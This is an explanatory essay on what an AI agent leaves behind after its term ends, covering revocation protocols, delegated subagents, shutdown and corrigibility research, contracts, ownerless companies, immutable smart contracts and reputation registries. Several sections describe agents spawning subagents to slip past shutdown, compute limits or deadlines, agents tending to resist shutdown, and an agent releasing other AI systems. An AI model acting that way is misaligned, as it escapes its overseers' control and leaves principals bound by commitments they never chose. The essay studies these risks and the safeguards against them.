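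Zhu and Wang designed a four-step protocol for this problem. It starts from the root permission, the original grant from which all the agent's delegated permissions derive.

1. **Cut the root.** The company retires the current version of the root permission. In the same operation it freezes a list of every system that work under that permission can reach, and a list of every message still in transit between them. Nobody can now issue or extend a permission under the old version, but work that already has one continues for the moment.
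2. **Block each point of effect.** Every system where an effect can happen sets up its own barrier and from then on refuses anything that relies on the retired permission. An effect that the system accepted before its barrier went up counts as done, and the system has to issue a receipt for it.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique identifier. The messages that systems report sending, the messages on the frozen list and the messages with a recorded outcome have to match exactly. A message's outcome is that a listed system accepted it, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.
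4. **Combine the reports.** Each system signs a report on its barrier, its open work and its messages, and a separate verifier combines them into one verdict.

The verdict is "quiescent" if every system on the list has reported, every barrier is up and all work and messages are accounted for. It is "not quiescent" if the verifier knows of something still open, such as a job in a queue. If the verifier knows of nothing open but lacks some of the evidence, the verdict is "indeterminate". A timeout or an agent's assurance that it has stopped cannot change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent".

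Santos-Grueiro uses "quiescence" to mean that all work under an authorisation has stopped. Zhu and Wang use the term more narrowly, since work may continue under a different permission. But their condition is stricter than closure, because it rules out every new effect under the old permission, even those the principal would welcome. If the wholesaler still wanted its quotes, it would have to authorise them under a new permission.

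Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases. The most informative ones schedule the same effect in advance and then try different ways to stop it. Cancellation alone failed in both cases. The worker confirmed the cancellation, but the effect still happened. Cutting the root without a barrier also failed in the one case that tried it. Cutting the root and adding a barrier stopped the effect in both cases, and the barrier still held after a restart. All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

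These tests all ran on one local system, with harmless records in place of real orders and no outside service. They are good evidence that the barrier is responsible for the results and that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show that any existing quote service could take part. A proof covers the general case, but it assumes that the frozen list is complete. If the agent had used a service that nobody knew about, the verdict could be "quiescent" while that service kept working.

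The protocol also excludes rollback, which means undoing effects that have already happened. If the supplier accepted a reservation an hour before the barrier went up, the certificate lists it and the wholesaler still owes the deposit. Cancelling the reservation would be new work that needs its own permission. The protocol doesn't erase information that someone has already seen, either.

### The service that cannot prove it has stopped

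Zhu and Wang also prove a limit on what any such protocol can certify. They call a service opaque if it offers no complete list of its open work and no way to block it. The proof compares two possible worlds:

- In one, the service has no work left under the retired permission.
- In the other, it has one delayed job that can still cause an effect.

An outside observer sees the same things in both worlds, so any method of judging, even a randomized one, must give each answer with the same probability in both. If the method sometimes certifies the service as quiescent, it will sometimes be wrong in the second world, and if it never does, it will withhold a correct certificate in the first. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate", and more computing power or a cleverer verifier would not change that.

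The wholesaler's quote service may well have a button for cancelling orders but no way to see what happens next. In that case the wholesaler can't honestly record the three subagents as stopped. It could tell its suppliers, with whom it has some influence, to refuse reservations from the service, but it would have to know which suppliers the service uses.

### A subagent that also works for someone else

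*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents can keep running "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates the agent that started them, and recommends that an interruption pass down to them. But suppose one of the three subagents also collects quotes for a toolmaker, which authorised it separately. If the wholesaler's shutdown stops that subagent entirely, the toolmaker loses a service it has every right to use.

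Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They draw the agents as a network *G*, with an arrow for each delegation. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a legitimate source. When someone withdraws a delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of all agents with authority, and the backslash means "except". In words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it went through the withdrawn delegation. The shared subagent keeps its authority because the toolmaker's chain remains.

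The rule also applies to agents that a local shutdown would miss. If the subagent had passed some of the wholesaler's work to an agent at another company, a revocation limited to the quote service's own records would leave that agent running.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. The rule preserved the agent every time, while a shutdown that passes down to everything below revoked it every time. Many of these cases are repeated runs, so they cover far fewer than 320 distinct situations, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves. The test shows that the rule works as intended, but it doesn't measure how common shared subagents are.

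If the wholesaler and the toolmaker withdraw on the same day and the service processes each request separately, it finds the other company's permission each time and leaves the subagent running. The service has to remove both delegations first and then check who still has authority. Handling withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated groups of withdrawals.

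The rule determines who keeps authority, but not what happens to half-finished work. The shared subagent might continue the wholesaler's order using the toolmaker's permission. Zhu and Wang's protocol prevents this by requiring a fresh decision for each job. A job may switch to another permission only if that permission is current and sufficient by itself, and the job must stay unchanged and gain no new powers. The toolmaker never agreed to pay deposits on bearings for the wholesaler, so the subagent should keep running but drop the order.

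### Why an agent starts subagents and leaves them running

The wholesaler's agent may have started three subagents simply because three collect quotes faster than one, and left them running because nothing in its instructions rewarded stopping them.

Armstrong, who described robots that evade an impact penalty by building a second robot, made the general case in an earlier post, *The subagent problem is really hard*. Whatever an agent's goal is, a subagent with the same goal will almost always help achieve it. Once the subagent exists, the agent has no reason to stop it. This holds even for an agent that accepts or wants its own shutdown, because that preference covers only itself.

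Armstrong adds that restrictions on an agent can give it a reason to delegate. An agent with limited computing time can stay within its limit by building a subagent that has none. A fixed term is the same kind of restriction. An agent whose goal extends past month twelve can stop at the deadline and leave the remaining work to a subagent that has no deadline.

An agent can start another AI model with a paragraph of instructions, and that model doesn't need to be perfectly reliable to collect quotes. A reader of the post objected that humans are capable minds and still cannot make subagents that reliably follow their goals. This is some reason to doubt that an agent could make a perfectly reliable subagent. But a subagent that misunderstands its instructions may be worse for the wholesaler than one that follows them.

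A rule that an agent must stop its subagents needs a definition of "subagent", and Armstrong doubts that a good one exists. He asks whether a company counts, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally exchange messages. The best definition in the post is something that reacts to events and can plan. That would cover the three subagents but not the nine scheduled jobs, which follow fixed rules and may well move more money. It would also give an agent a reason to build things that fall just outside it.

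### Passing on the willingness to stop

An agent could build its subagents so that people can stop them, instead of stopping them itself. AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) says that an agent should shut down safely when someone presses a button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also pass this shutdown behaviour on to any new subsystem it creates. None of the designs examined in the paper met all of these requirements.

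Armstrong later argued that the demand about subagents is not enough by itself. A contract can bind people as firmly as a subagent that ignores all later instructions, but a rule against such subagents would not cover contracts. On this view, what matters is whether people can still change course, whatever form the commitment takes.

More recent designs have made progress on keeping the agent itself correctable. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes without losing performance. An agent with such a goal has an incentive to let people override it in the middle of an action and a disincentive to deliberately modify itself. But an agent can start a subagent with a different goal without modifying itself.

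*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions that the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes about an agent, including that its preferences are consistent and that it does not care in itself whether anyone has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent acts on its preferences about consequences, so it will tend to prevent its shutdown if it expects to achieve more by running than by being off.

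Thornley's solution is to remove the preference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that the agent would have incomplete preferences and be neutral about how long it runs. It could prefer a profitable twelve months to an unprofitable twelve months, but it would have no preference between twelve months and fourteen. An extra dollar on one side would break an ordinary tie, but it doesn't create a preference here, so the agent won't give up anything to postpone its shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work from April 2026 in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues pursue the approach in language models as well as in agents trained by reward.

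Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that such an agent will always prefer subagents that people can shut down, but offers two reasons for optimism:

- The easiest way for an AI agent to make another is to copy itself, and an exact copy would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that is not neutral, it would have to retrain the copy, and would then face its own problem of making an AI do what it wants. People could also watch for such attempts and train against them.
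- A neutral agent will not pay any cost to avoid an earlier shutdown. It therefore has no reason to spend effort on hiding its subagents, and people will probably notice them.

The point about hiding is the stronger of the two. The wholesaler's agent placed its order openly, and anyone who had read its messages would have found the three subagents. The point about copying is weaker when agents can hire other people's AI systems. The quote service supplied its own systems, and nothing about the wholesaler's agent determined how they would respond to a shutdown request.

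Neither reason solves the problem noted earlier, that an agent can be indifferent to when it stops and still leave influence behind. Even if every option ends with the agent's shutdown at month twelve, an agent whose goal counts sales after that date will prefer the option that leaves three subagents running.

### Giving an agent the goal of being shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) explores the more unusual idea of making shutdown the agent's main goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version, a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which an agent receives negative rewards while it runs and zero once it is off. The drawback is that the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can and does no useful work.

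Conitzer's answer is to make shutdown difficult. The AI works inside a fairly weak enclosure with a shutdown button just outside it, and a much stronger enclosure surrounds both. An AI too weak to reach the button does best by pursuing its secondary goal, which is the job that people want done. An AI strong enough to be dangerous should also be strong enough to reach the button, and will press it because shutdown is its primary goal. The designers have to choose the inner barrier so that every dangerous ability also lets the AI reach the button. For example, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when the AI visits it.

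Conitzer worries that an AI whose main goal is to be off may first release other AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds. In the wholesaler's case, this motive could last well beyond the term, because the company may want the agent back to change the ordering system. An agent that wanted to stay off would have a reason to leave something behind to prevent its return.

Conitzer therefore counts releasing other AI systems as a dangerous ability, and asks what would guarantee that no AI with such an ability ever exists. An informal theorem gives this guarantee under four assumptions: every dangerous level of ability has a lower level above which an AI can reach the button; developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one; that AI presses the button at once; and the developers then stop building stronger AI.

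Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents them mainly to show how much could go wrong. *The Law of Stop* (2026) disputes the last one, arguing that no engineer can guarantee what developers will do after a shutdown. It concludes that regulators should not rely on the agent's willingness to stop, and should require permissions and barriers that work without its cooperation.

I think that conclusion is right for the three subagents. Even an agent with an ideal attitude to its own shutdown could have ordered them in month eleven, and by month thirteen its attitude has no effect on whether the service makes another reservation.

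## Contracts, companies and blockchain code that outlast the term

Someone with access to the machines running the three subagents could stop them. The five-year bearings contract does not depend on a running process, so switching off the agent does not change it. To get out, the wholesaler needs an existing right under the contract to leave, the manufacturer's consent, or enough money to pay damages for breaking it.

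### Why the wholesaler is still bound

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will have the power to affect the principal's legal relations. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from this definition. When a purchasing manager signs for a company, the contract is between the company and the supplier, so the manager can resign the next day without affecting it.

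Lawyers dispute whether software can be an agent in this sense, and Desai and Riedl themselves think that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand AI agents. The dispute doesn't help the wholesaler much, because an agent's signature binds its principal, and if the AI system is only a tool, the wholesaler used it to sign. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no person reviewed what the programs did.

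*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its customer-service chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Desai and Riedl also mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices that its AI software had quoted to customers.

The wholesaler would have a better case if its mandate had forbidden contracts longer than a year and the manufacturer had known this. But knowingly accepting the benefits of an unauthorised deal may count as approving it, and the wholesaler has been taking deliveries at the contract price since month ten.

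### What the bearings contract costs to leave

Suppose the wholesaler spends $100,000 a month under the contract, and another manufacturer would supply the same bearings for $92,000. Ignoring interest, staying for the remaining 57 months costs 57 × $8,000 = $456,000 more than buying elsewhere, so leaving saves money only if ending the contract costs less than that.

A break clause lets one side end a contract early on stated terms. Suppose the wholesaler can use one on the contract's second anniversary, for a fee of $90,000 that repays the discount the agent obtained in months ten to twelve. The anniversary falls at the end of month 33, so the wholesaler pays the higher price for another 21 months, and the total is 21 × $8,000 + $90,000 = $258,000. The wholesaler doesn't need anyone's consent to end the contract but must give notice on time. The clause exists only if the agent negotiated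 it, and an agent that counted only this year's profit would have traded it away for a bigger discount.

Assignment transfers the contract to another buyer. A smaller firm that now pays $96,000 a month for a similar quantity would pay $4,000 a month more under this contract. The wholesaler would have to compensate it with $4,000 for each of 57 months, or $228,000, and perhaps spend another $20,000 on legal fees. The manufacturer could object that it agreed to supply the wholesaler's needs, not another firm's. Even if the manufacturer accepts the new buyer, the wholesaler usually still has to pay if that buyer defaults, unless the manufacturer expressly releases it.

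The price of a negotiated release depends on whether the manufacturer has spare capacity. Suppose it makes $25,000 profit on each month's orders. If it has a waiting list and can replace the wholesaler within eight months, it loses 8 × $25,000 = $200,000. The wholesaler could pay up to $248,000 before assignment became cheaper, so a deal is possible. If the factory has idle capacity, the manufacturer could have served both the wholesaler and a new customer, so it loses 57 × $25,000 = $1,425,000, and no price suits both sides.

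The wholesaler could also stop ordering and pay damages, which aim to put the manufacturer where it would have been had the wholesaler kept its promise. Damages would therefore be roughly $200,000 or $1,425,000, plus, say, $80,000 in legal costs. The wholesaler can't see the manufacturer's order book, so it may not learn which figure applies until after it has broken the contract.

| Route | Who has to agree | Cost to the wholesaler |
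|---|---|---|
| Stay to the end | Nobody | $456,000 |
| Break clause | Nobody, if the clause exists | $258,000 |
| Assignment | The new buyer, and the manufacturer for a clean exit | $248,000, and more if the new buyer defaults |
| Negotiated release | The manufacturer | $200,000 to $248,000 if the factory is busy; no deal if it is idle |
| Breach | Nobody | $280,000 if the factory is busy; $1,505,000 if it is idle |

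Leaving can also hurt people who receive none of this money. If the manufacturer hired a second shift to fill the wholesaler's orders, a payment to the company does not save those workers' jobs.

The contract also guarantees the wholesaler a supply of bearings, a benefit it wanted and the table leaves out, so a smaller change might serve it better. If the two companies reduced the commitment from all of the wholesaler's bearings to 70% of them, the wholesaler would save up to 30% of $456,000, or $136,800. A busy manufacturer would lose 30% of $200,000, or $60,000. If the wholesaler paid the manufacturer an amount between those figures to agree to the change, both would be better off, and much of the restriction that nobody at the wholesaler chose would be gone.

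Automatic renewal can extend a five-year contract to ten years. Suppose the contract renews for another five years unless the wholesaler objects at least six months before it ends. The deadline is the end of month 63, more than four years after the agent's last day, and missing it costs the wholesaler another $480,000 (60 months × $8,000). The manufacturer's reminder may well go to a mailbox that the agent has given back and nobody reads anymore.

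Exclusivity extends to purchases that nobody had in mind when the agent signed. If the wholesaler starts a new product line in year three, it may have to buy those bearings from the same manufacturer too. In the European Union, competition law would give the wholesaler some help. The EU's general exemption for supply agreements doesn't cover commitments to buy more than 80% of one's needs from one supplier for longer than five years, and it generally treats commitments that renew automatically beyond five years as indefinite. A commitment to buy 70% would be below the threshold. Losing the exemption doesn't make the clause void, but it gives the buyer some bargaining power.

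### A kill switch written into the contract

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes what it calls a legal kill switch. A registry links each agent to an identified person or company, and a software component checks the agent's legally significant acts against the contracts that govern it. The parties agree in advance which events will end the agent's authority, such as a breach, an expiry date or an instruction from the principal. They also agree how much notice to give and how long anyone has to fix the problem first. If one of these events occurs and the agreed periods have passed:

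1. The central system sends the revocation to the component that checks the agent, which then refuses any further acts.
2. Every credential that the agent passed on to its subagents becomes invalid, without a separate instruction for each.
3. The revocation goes to the other companies' components, which refuse any request made with the old credentials.
4. The registry marks the agent as revoked. A log records when its authority ended in law and when it actually stopped, so the parties can measure the gap.

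If stopping the agent outright would cause heavy losses, the parties can narrow its powers instead.

This would help with the three subagents if the quote service had joined the scheme, although cancelling credentials does not stop work that needs no further permission. It does little about the bearings contract, because the agent has nothing left to do under it. The wholesaler also cannot cancel a promise to the manufacturer with a revocation document that the manufacturer never accepted.

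The manufacturer could have accepted a right to cancel at the start. The supply contract might let the wholesaler cancel within 60 days of the end of the agent's mandate, for a sum fixed in advance. The paper provides for clauses that fix damages. The manufacturer would charge for the right to cancel, probably by offering a smaller discount, but the wholesaler would know the cost of leaving before it signed.

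Linking contracts in this way can also backfire. The paper mentions that a revocation under one contract could count as a default under another. If several such clauses were in force, the wholesaler might be unable to switch off its agent without defaulting on other contracts, which would give it a strong reason to keep the agent running.

The scheme is still a design. The paper leaves to future work the technical specification for the protocol that other companies would use to verify an agent's authority, and lists empirical validation among its open questions. Revoking an agent's authority does not, by itself, end the wholesaler's liability to people who reasonably believe the agent still has it.

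### The shop in San Francisco

In the best-known case of an AI-run business, people took the lease and formally employed the staff, although headlines about such businesses can suggest that agents already do both. An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI systems behave in real businesses, gave it $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease. "We did have to sign the lease," co-founder Lukas Petersson said in an interview quoted by Moneywise. His co-founder, Axel Backlund, told ABC News the same, according to Good Morning America. Moneywise also reports that the company's staff still approve significant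 purchases.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Luna selected two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. At a café the company runs in Sweden, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* describes this as the first time an AI fired a human, which overstates Luna's role. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

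Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but a tablet KQED photographed in the shop for its December report showed the name Claude Fable 5.2. Replacing the model left the lease and the jobs in place because both depend on Andon Labs. If the company ended the experiment, it would owe the remaining rent and could negotiate with the landlord like any other tenant. The workers might lose their jobs, but they could bring claims against the company as they could against any ordinary employer.

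An agent that forgets its own rules while working, as Luna did with its policy, may also leave commitments off the list it gives its principal at the hand-back.

### A company with no owner

The wholesaler's subsidiary can continue without the agent. The law treats a company as a person separate from whoever formed it, so the subsidiary holds the warehouse lease in its own name. The wholesaler owns the subsidiary and can replace the director or close the company through the usual legal procedure. If the rent is $5,000 a month and the lease has 30 months left, the subsidiary still owes $150,000. The landlord might accept six months' rent, or $30,000, to end the lease early. If the wholesaler did not guarantee the lease, it could also let the subsidiary fail, in which case the director would lose the job and the landlord would bear most of the loss.

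The subsidiary would be much harder to deal with if nobody owned it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows such a company. The argument concerns the limited liability company, a common American business form whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms a company and becomes its only member.
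2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company acts. It requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

Through the company, the software can own property, sign contracts and sue without becoming a legal person itself. The obvious obstacle is that many states base their law on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the act doesn't list it among the rules an agreement can't change. If that reading fails, two companies could each become the other's only member, so that both would have a member and no human would own either.

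Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the mechanism in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and thought it dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, and he doubted governments could stop them. Most countries allow software to control most types of company, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if its current one tightens the rules. States compete for registrations, so they have little reason to be strict, and they often don't know who controls the companies they register. In March 2025 the US Treasury dropped its requirement that companies formed in the country report their owners, which by LoPucki's reasoning makes this problem worse.

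Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes as a supposed loophole. Bayern's case rests on what the statutes leave open, and a judge could decide that a company needs at least one member regardless of its operating agreement. There are also practical obstacles, since a company has to file reports, pay fees and taxes, and usually keep a bank account, and a bank may refuse a customer with no owner. These obstacles would probably defeat a careless attempt, but they don't make an ownerless company impossible, because software with money can hire a person to sign the forms.

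Several states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws largely do not affect Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, comes closer to blocking it, because the bill would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

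If the wholesaler's agent had used Bayern's method to set up the subsidiary, the wholesaler could not simply dismiss the director, because it would not own the company. The state could still dissolve the company for failing to file reports, and an unpaid landlord could sue it. Both would take time, and while they did, the landlord would have no owner to negotiate with.

### Code that nobody can withdraw

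A court can order a company to close, even one without an owner, but there are some computer programs that nobody can shut down. A blockchain is a shared record maintained by a network of independent computers. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and it runs whenever a user sends it a valid request. By default nobody can change or delete it. If its developers want someone to be able to update it, they must set that up before they publish it.

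Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays into a pool and later uses a secret code to withdraw the same amount to a different account. If enough people use the pool, observers can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

At first the developers could change the pools. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, explains how they gave up this control. Each pool had an "operator", who could replace the part of the program that checked withdrawals and could transfer the operator role to another address. In May 2020 the developers installed a final version of the checking program, to which more than 1,100 people had contributed, and then transferred the operator role to the "zero address", a placeholder for which no key exists. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado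 Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) quotes co-founder Roman Storm calling the result "completely trustless and unstoppable". The developers seem to have missed a few pools. Ten of those that the US government later sanctioned still had an operator, though most of the ten had seen little or no use.

An agent can give up a key by returning it or destroying it, but only returning it gives the principal control. Suppose the wholesaler's agent put $200,000 into a smart contract that pays a rebate to any approved buyer who places an order. If the agent returns the key that controls updates, the wholesaler can change the rebate or recover the money. If the agent transfers that control to the zero address, the rebates continue until the money runs out. An inspector would find no keys left with the agent in either case, so the wholesaler would have to check that it had received a working key for everything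 the agent built.

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. The office had concluded that the service helped launder stolen money, including more than $455 million taken by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by the North Korean government, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The ban covered 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which nobody could change, and six users sued over it.

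The users won their appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The relevant law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. In a passage quoted by the property-law blog inversecondemnation, it also held that they were not really contracts, because they involve only one party. This is an important difference from the bearings contract, where the wholesaler can offer the manufacturer money for a release, because nobody can accept such an offer on behalf of the Tornado Cash pools.

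The ruling is narrow. Its reasoning would probably not protect organisations that keep some control over their code, according to *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a commentary from the law firm BCLP. *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, from the law firm Reed Smith, notes that prosecutors can still pursue the people involved.

Governments can make such code less useful even though they cannot remove it. The pools need many users at once to provide privacy, so frightening users away weakens them. Willett's opinion also describes optional services around the pools, such as third parties who pay the network's fees for users, and a changeable program that lists these third parties. But pressure on users first affects those who obey the law. One of the six, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting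 Russian hackers, and another, Kevin Vitale, turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

On 18 March 2025, the Treasury asked the trial court to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group. Three days later it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) confirms. The Treasury described the removal as its own choice and asked the court to consider whether the case was now moot. Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the users suspected the Treasury wanted to keep the option of reimposing sanctions. In April 2025 the trial court ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. The core contracts still have no administrator,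 and no one can pause or upgrade them, according to L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, an entry on a site that assesses blockchain projects.

Giving up control did not protect the developers from prosecution. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or to violate sanctions. An AI agent can't go to prison or pay a fine out of its own money, so if the wholesaler's agent had released code like this, victims and prosecutors would probably turn to the wholesaler.

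Some lawmakers want to keep such code changeable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires organisations run on smart contracts to be able to upgrade or amend them, and Wyoming's 2021 law on such organisations includes this requirement. But according to the article, keeping the power to upgrade may bring the code back within reach of sanctions. *Van Loon* therefore gives developers a legal reason to destroy the key that would let somebody stop the program later.

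## Reputation and relationships

The wholesaler can read its bearings contract and look up its subsidiary in a public register, but it has no document recording the trust of its forty buyers, who learned over the year that they could usually rely on the agent's word. Several separate assets came out of that year, and the hand-back affects each differently.

- The buyers trust the agent itself because of its record. The hand-back leaves this belief alone, so a competitor that hired the same agent could still benefit from it.
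- They also trust a name. The agent signed its messages "Parts Desk" and sent them all from one account. The hand-back moves this asset to the wholesaler, which can put a different agent or a clerk behind the name, and many of the buyers won't notice.
- Some people whom the agent brought together now deal with each other by habit. In month four it put one buyer, a pump maker, in touch with the bearings manufacturer to sort out a late delivery. The two firms kept talking, and the pump maker has begun to order directly. The agent has no part in this anymore, so neither the hand-back nor a shutdown affects it.

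The wholesaler may well be glad of the first two. The third costs it sales. It can try to win the pump maker back with a better price, but it can't undo the introduction.

### Authority that lasts until someone hears it has ended

Trust can also cost the wholesaler money directly. Suppose one of the three subagents is still running in month thirteen and orders $18,000 of seals in the wholesaler's name, from a supplier that has filled such orders since month eleven. If the wholesaler cancelled the subagent's permission on the last day of the term but never told the supplier, it may still have to pay for the seals.

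The reason is a rule called apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines it as someone's power to bind a principal when a third party reasonably believes they may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Here the wholesaler had paid for the earlier orders without complaint. Cancelling an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent may act for the principal. Desai and Riedl explain that if the law favoured principals instead, a principal could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

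*Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company*, a 2004 Missouri Court of Appeals decision available on FindLaw, involved a human agent. David Field managed forklift lawsuits for Clark Equipment and for years had assigned them to a lawyer named Wayne Taff. In 1992 the company moved its forklift business into a subsidiary, which later became a separate company. Field moved with the business but stayed in the same city and kept assigning cases to Taff in the same way. The letterhead changed, but Taff thought the new name referred to a division of Clark Equipment. Clark Equipment later refused to pay more than $96,000 in fees and interest, arguing that Field had no longer been its agent. The court held that this made no difference, because the company had a duty to tell people who had dealt with its agent that the agency was over, and nobody had told Taff.

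The letterhead matters for the wholesaler. If the subagent writes from a new address because the company has taken back the old mailbox, a supplier may think no more of it than Taff did.

The remedy is to give notice. Partnership law has detailed rules for this because a partner who leaves a firm may still look like a partner. Under Britain's *Partnership Act 1890*, anyone who deals with a firm may treat its apparent members as real ones until they have notice of a change. An announcement in the official gazette counts as notice to strangers, but a firm must notify its existing customers some other way. American rules add time limits. An official comment published by the Maine Legislature advises a firm to notify all its known creditors. The firm can also file a public statement that cuts the departed partner's "lingering agency power" to 90 days. In Delaware, a departed partner can still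 bind the firm for up to a year under certain conditions, according to Counsel Stack's *Dissociated partner's power to bind and liability to partnership* (2026). A filed statement counts as notice there after 60 days, according to LegalFix's *Statement of dissociation* (2019).

None of these filings covers an AI agent, so the wholesaler would have to write to each buyer and supplier and publish a general statement for everyone else. To do that, it needs to know whom the agent dealt with, and the only record may be in the agent's own files. It also needs to act quickly. *Superior Court Denies SJ, Leaves For Jury Whether Agent Had Authority*, a note by the law firm Morris James, describes a Delaware case in which a general manager signed a marketing deal two days after the company removed them from the post. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the deal bound the company.

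Software could make it easier to give notice that an agent's authority has ended than it is with human agents. Desai and Riedl point out that an AI agent can't buy anything online unless the seller's system cooperates, and that such systems can require proof of the agent's authority before each deal. A supplier whose system checked the wholesaler's permission on every order would learn at the next order that it had been cancelled. But this only works for orders, because a buyer who takes the agent's word that a batch is sound has no permission to check.

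### What a reputation registry keeps

The forty buyers' good opinion exists only in their memories and perhaps in some old emails. Developers are now building public registries that would record such opinions permanently. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for doing this on a blockchain, and its first audited version went live in January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a file describing it, its reputation registry holds customer feedback, and a third registry holds the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

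In an early draft of the standard, a customer gives an agent a score from 0 to 100. The customer can add two labels and a link to a longer review, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the review. RNWY, a vendor in this field, describes a later version that stores feedback as signed numbers. In the draft, the power to remove feedback is narrow:

- The customer who left a score can revoke it. The registry then marks the score as revoked, and anyone who asks for revoked feedback can still see it.
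- The agent's owner can't remove a bad score. The owner can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund, but so can anyone else.
- Nobody can delete the links and fingerprints stored on the blockchain. The designers intend this, because a record that people could edit would be useless for an audit.

If the forty buyers had used such a registry, the wholesaler could not remove the agent's reputation when it retired the agent. It could change the description to "no longer in service", but an average score of, say, 94 would stay under the agent's number for as long as the blockchain ran. That score might not mean much, because an owner can inflate a rating with invented customers. The draft acknowledges this and relies on other services to work out which reviewers to believe.

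The identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The scores are tied to the token's number, so they pass to the new owner. According to RNWY, a transfer clears the agent's registered payment address, and the new owner has to prove control of another one. This protects customers from paying the wrong party, but doesn't show whether the new owner's agent is any good. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on an Ethereum developer forum, one programmer objected that an agent may not produce the same results after a sale.

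Selling the token leaves a public trace, but if the owner keeps it and connects a different AI model to the same address, the registry may show no change.

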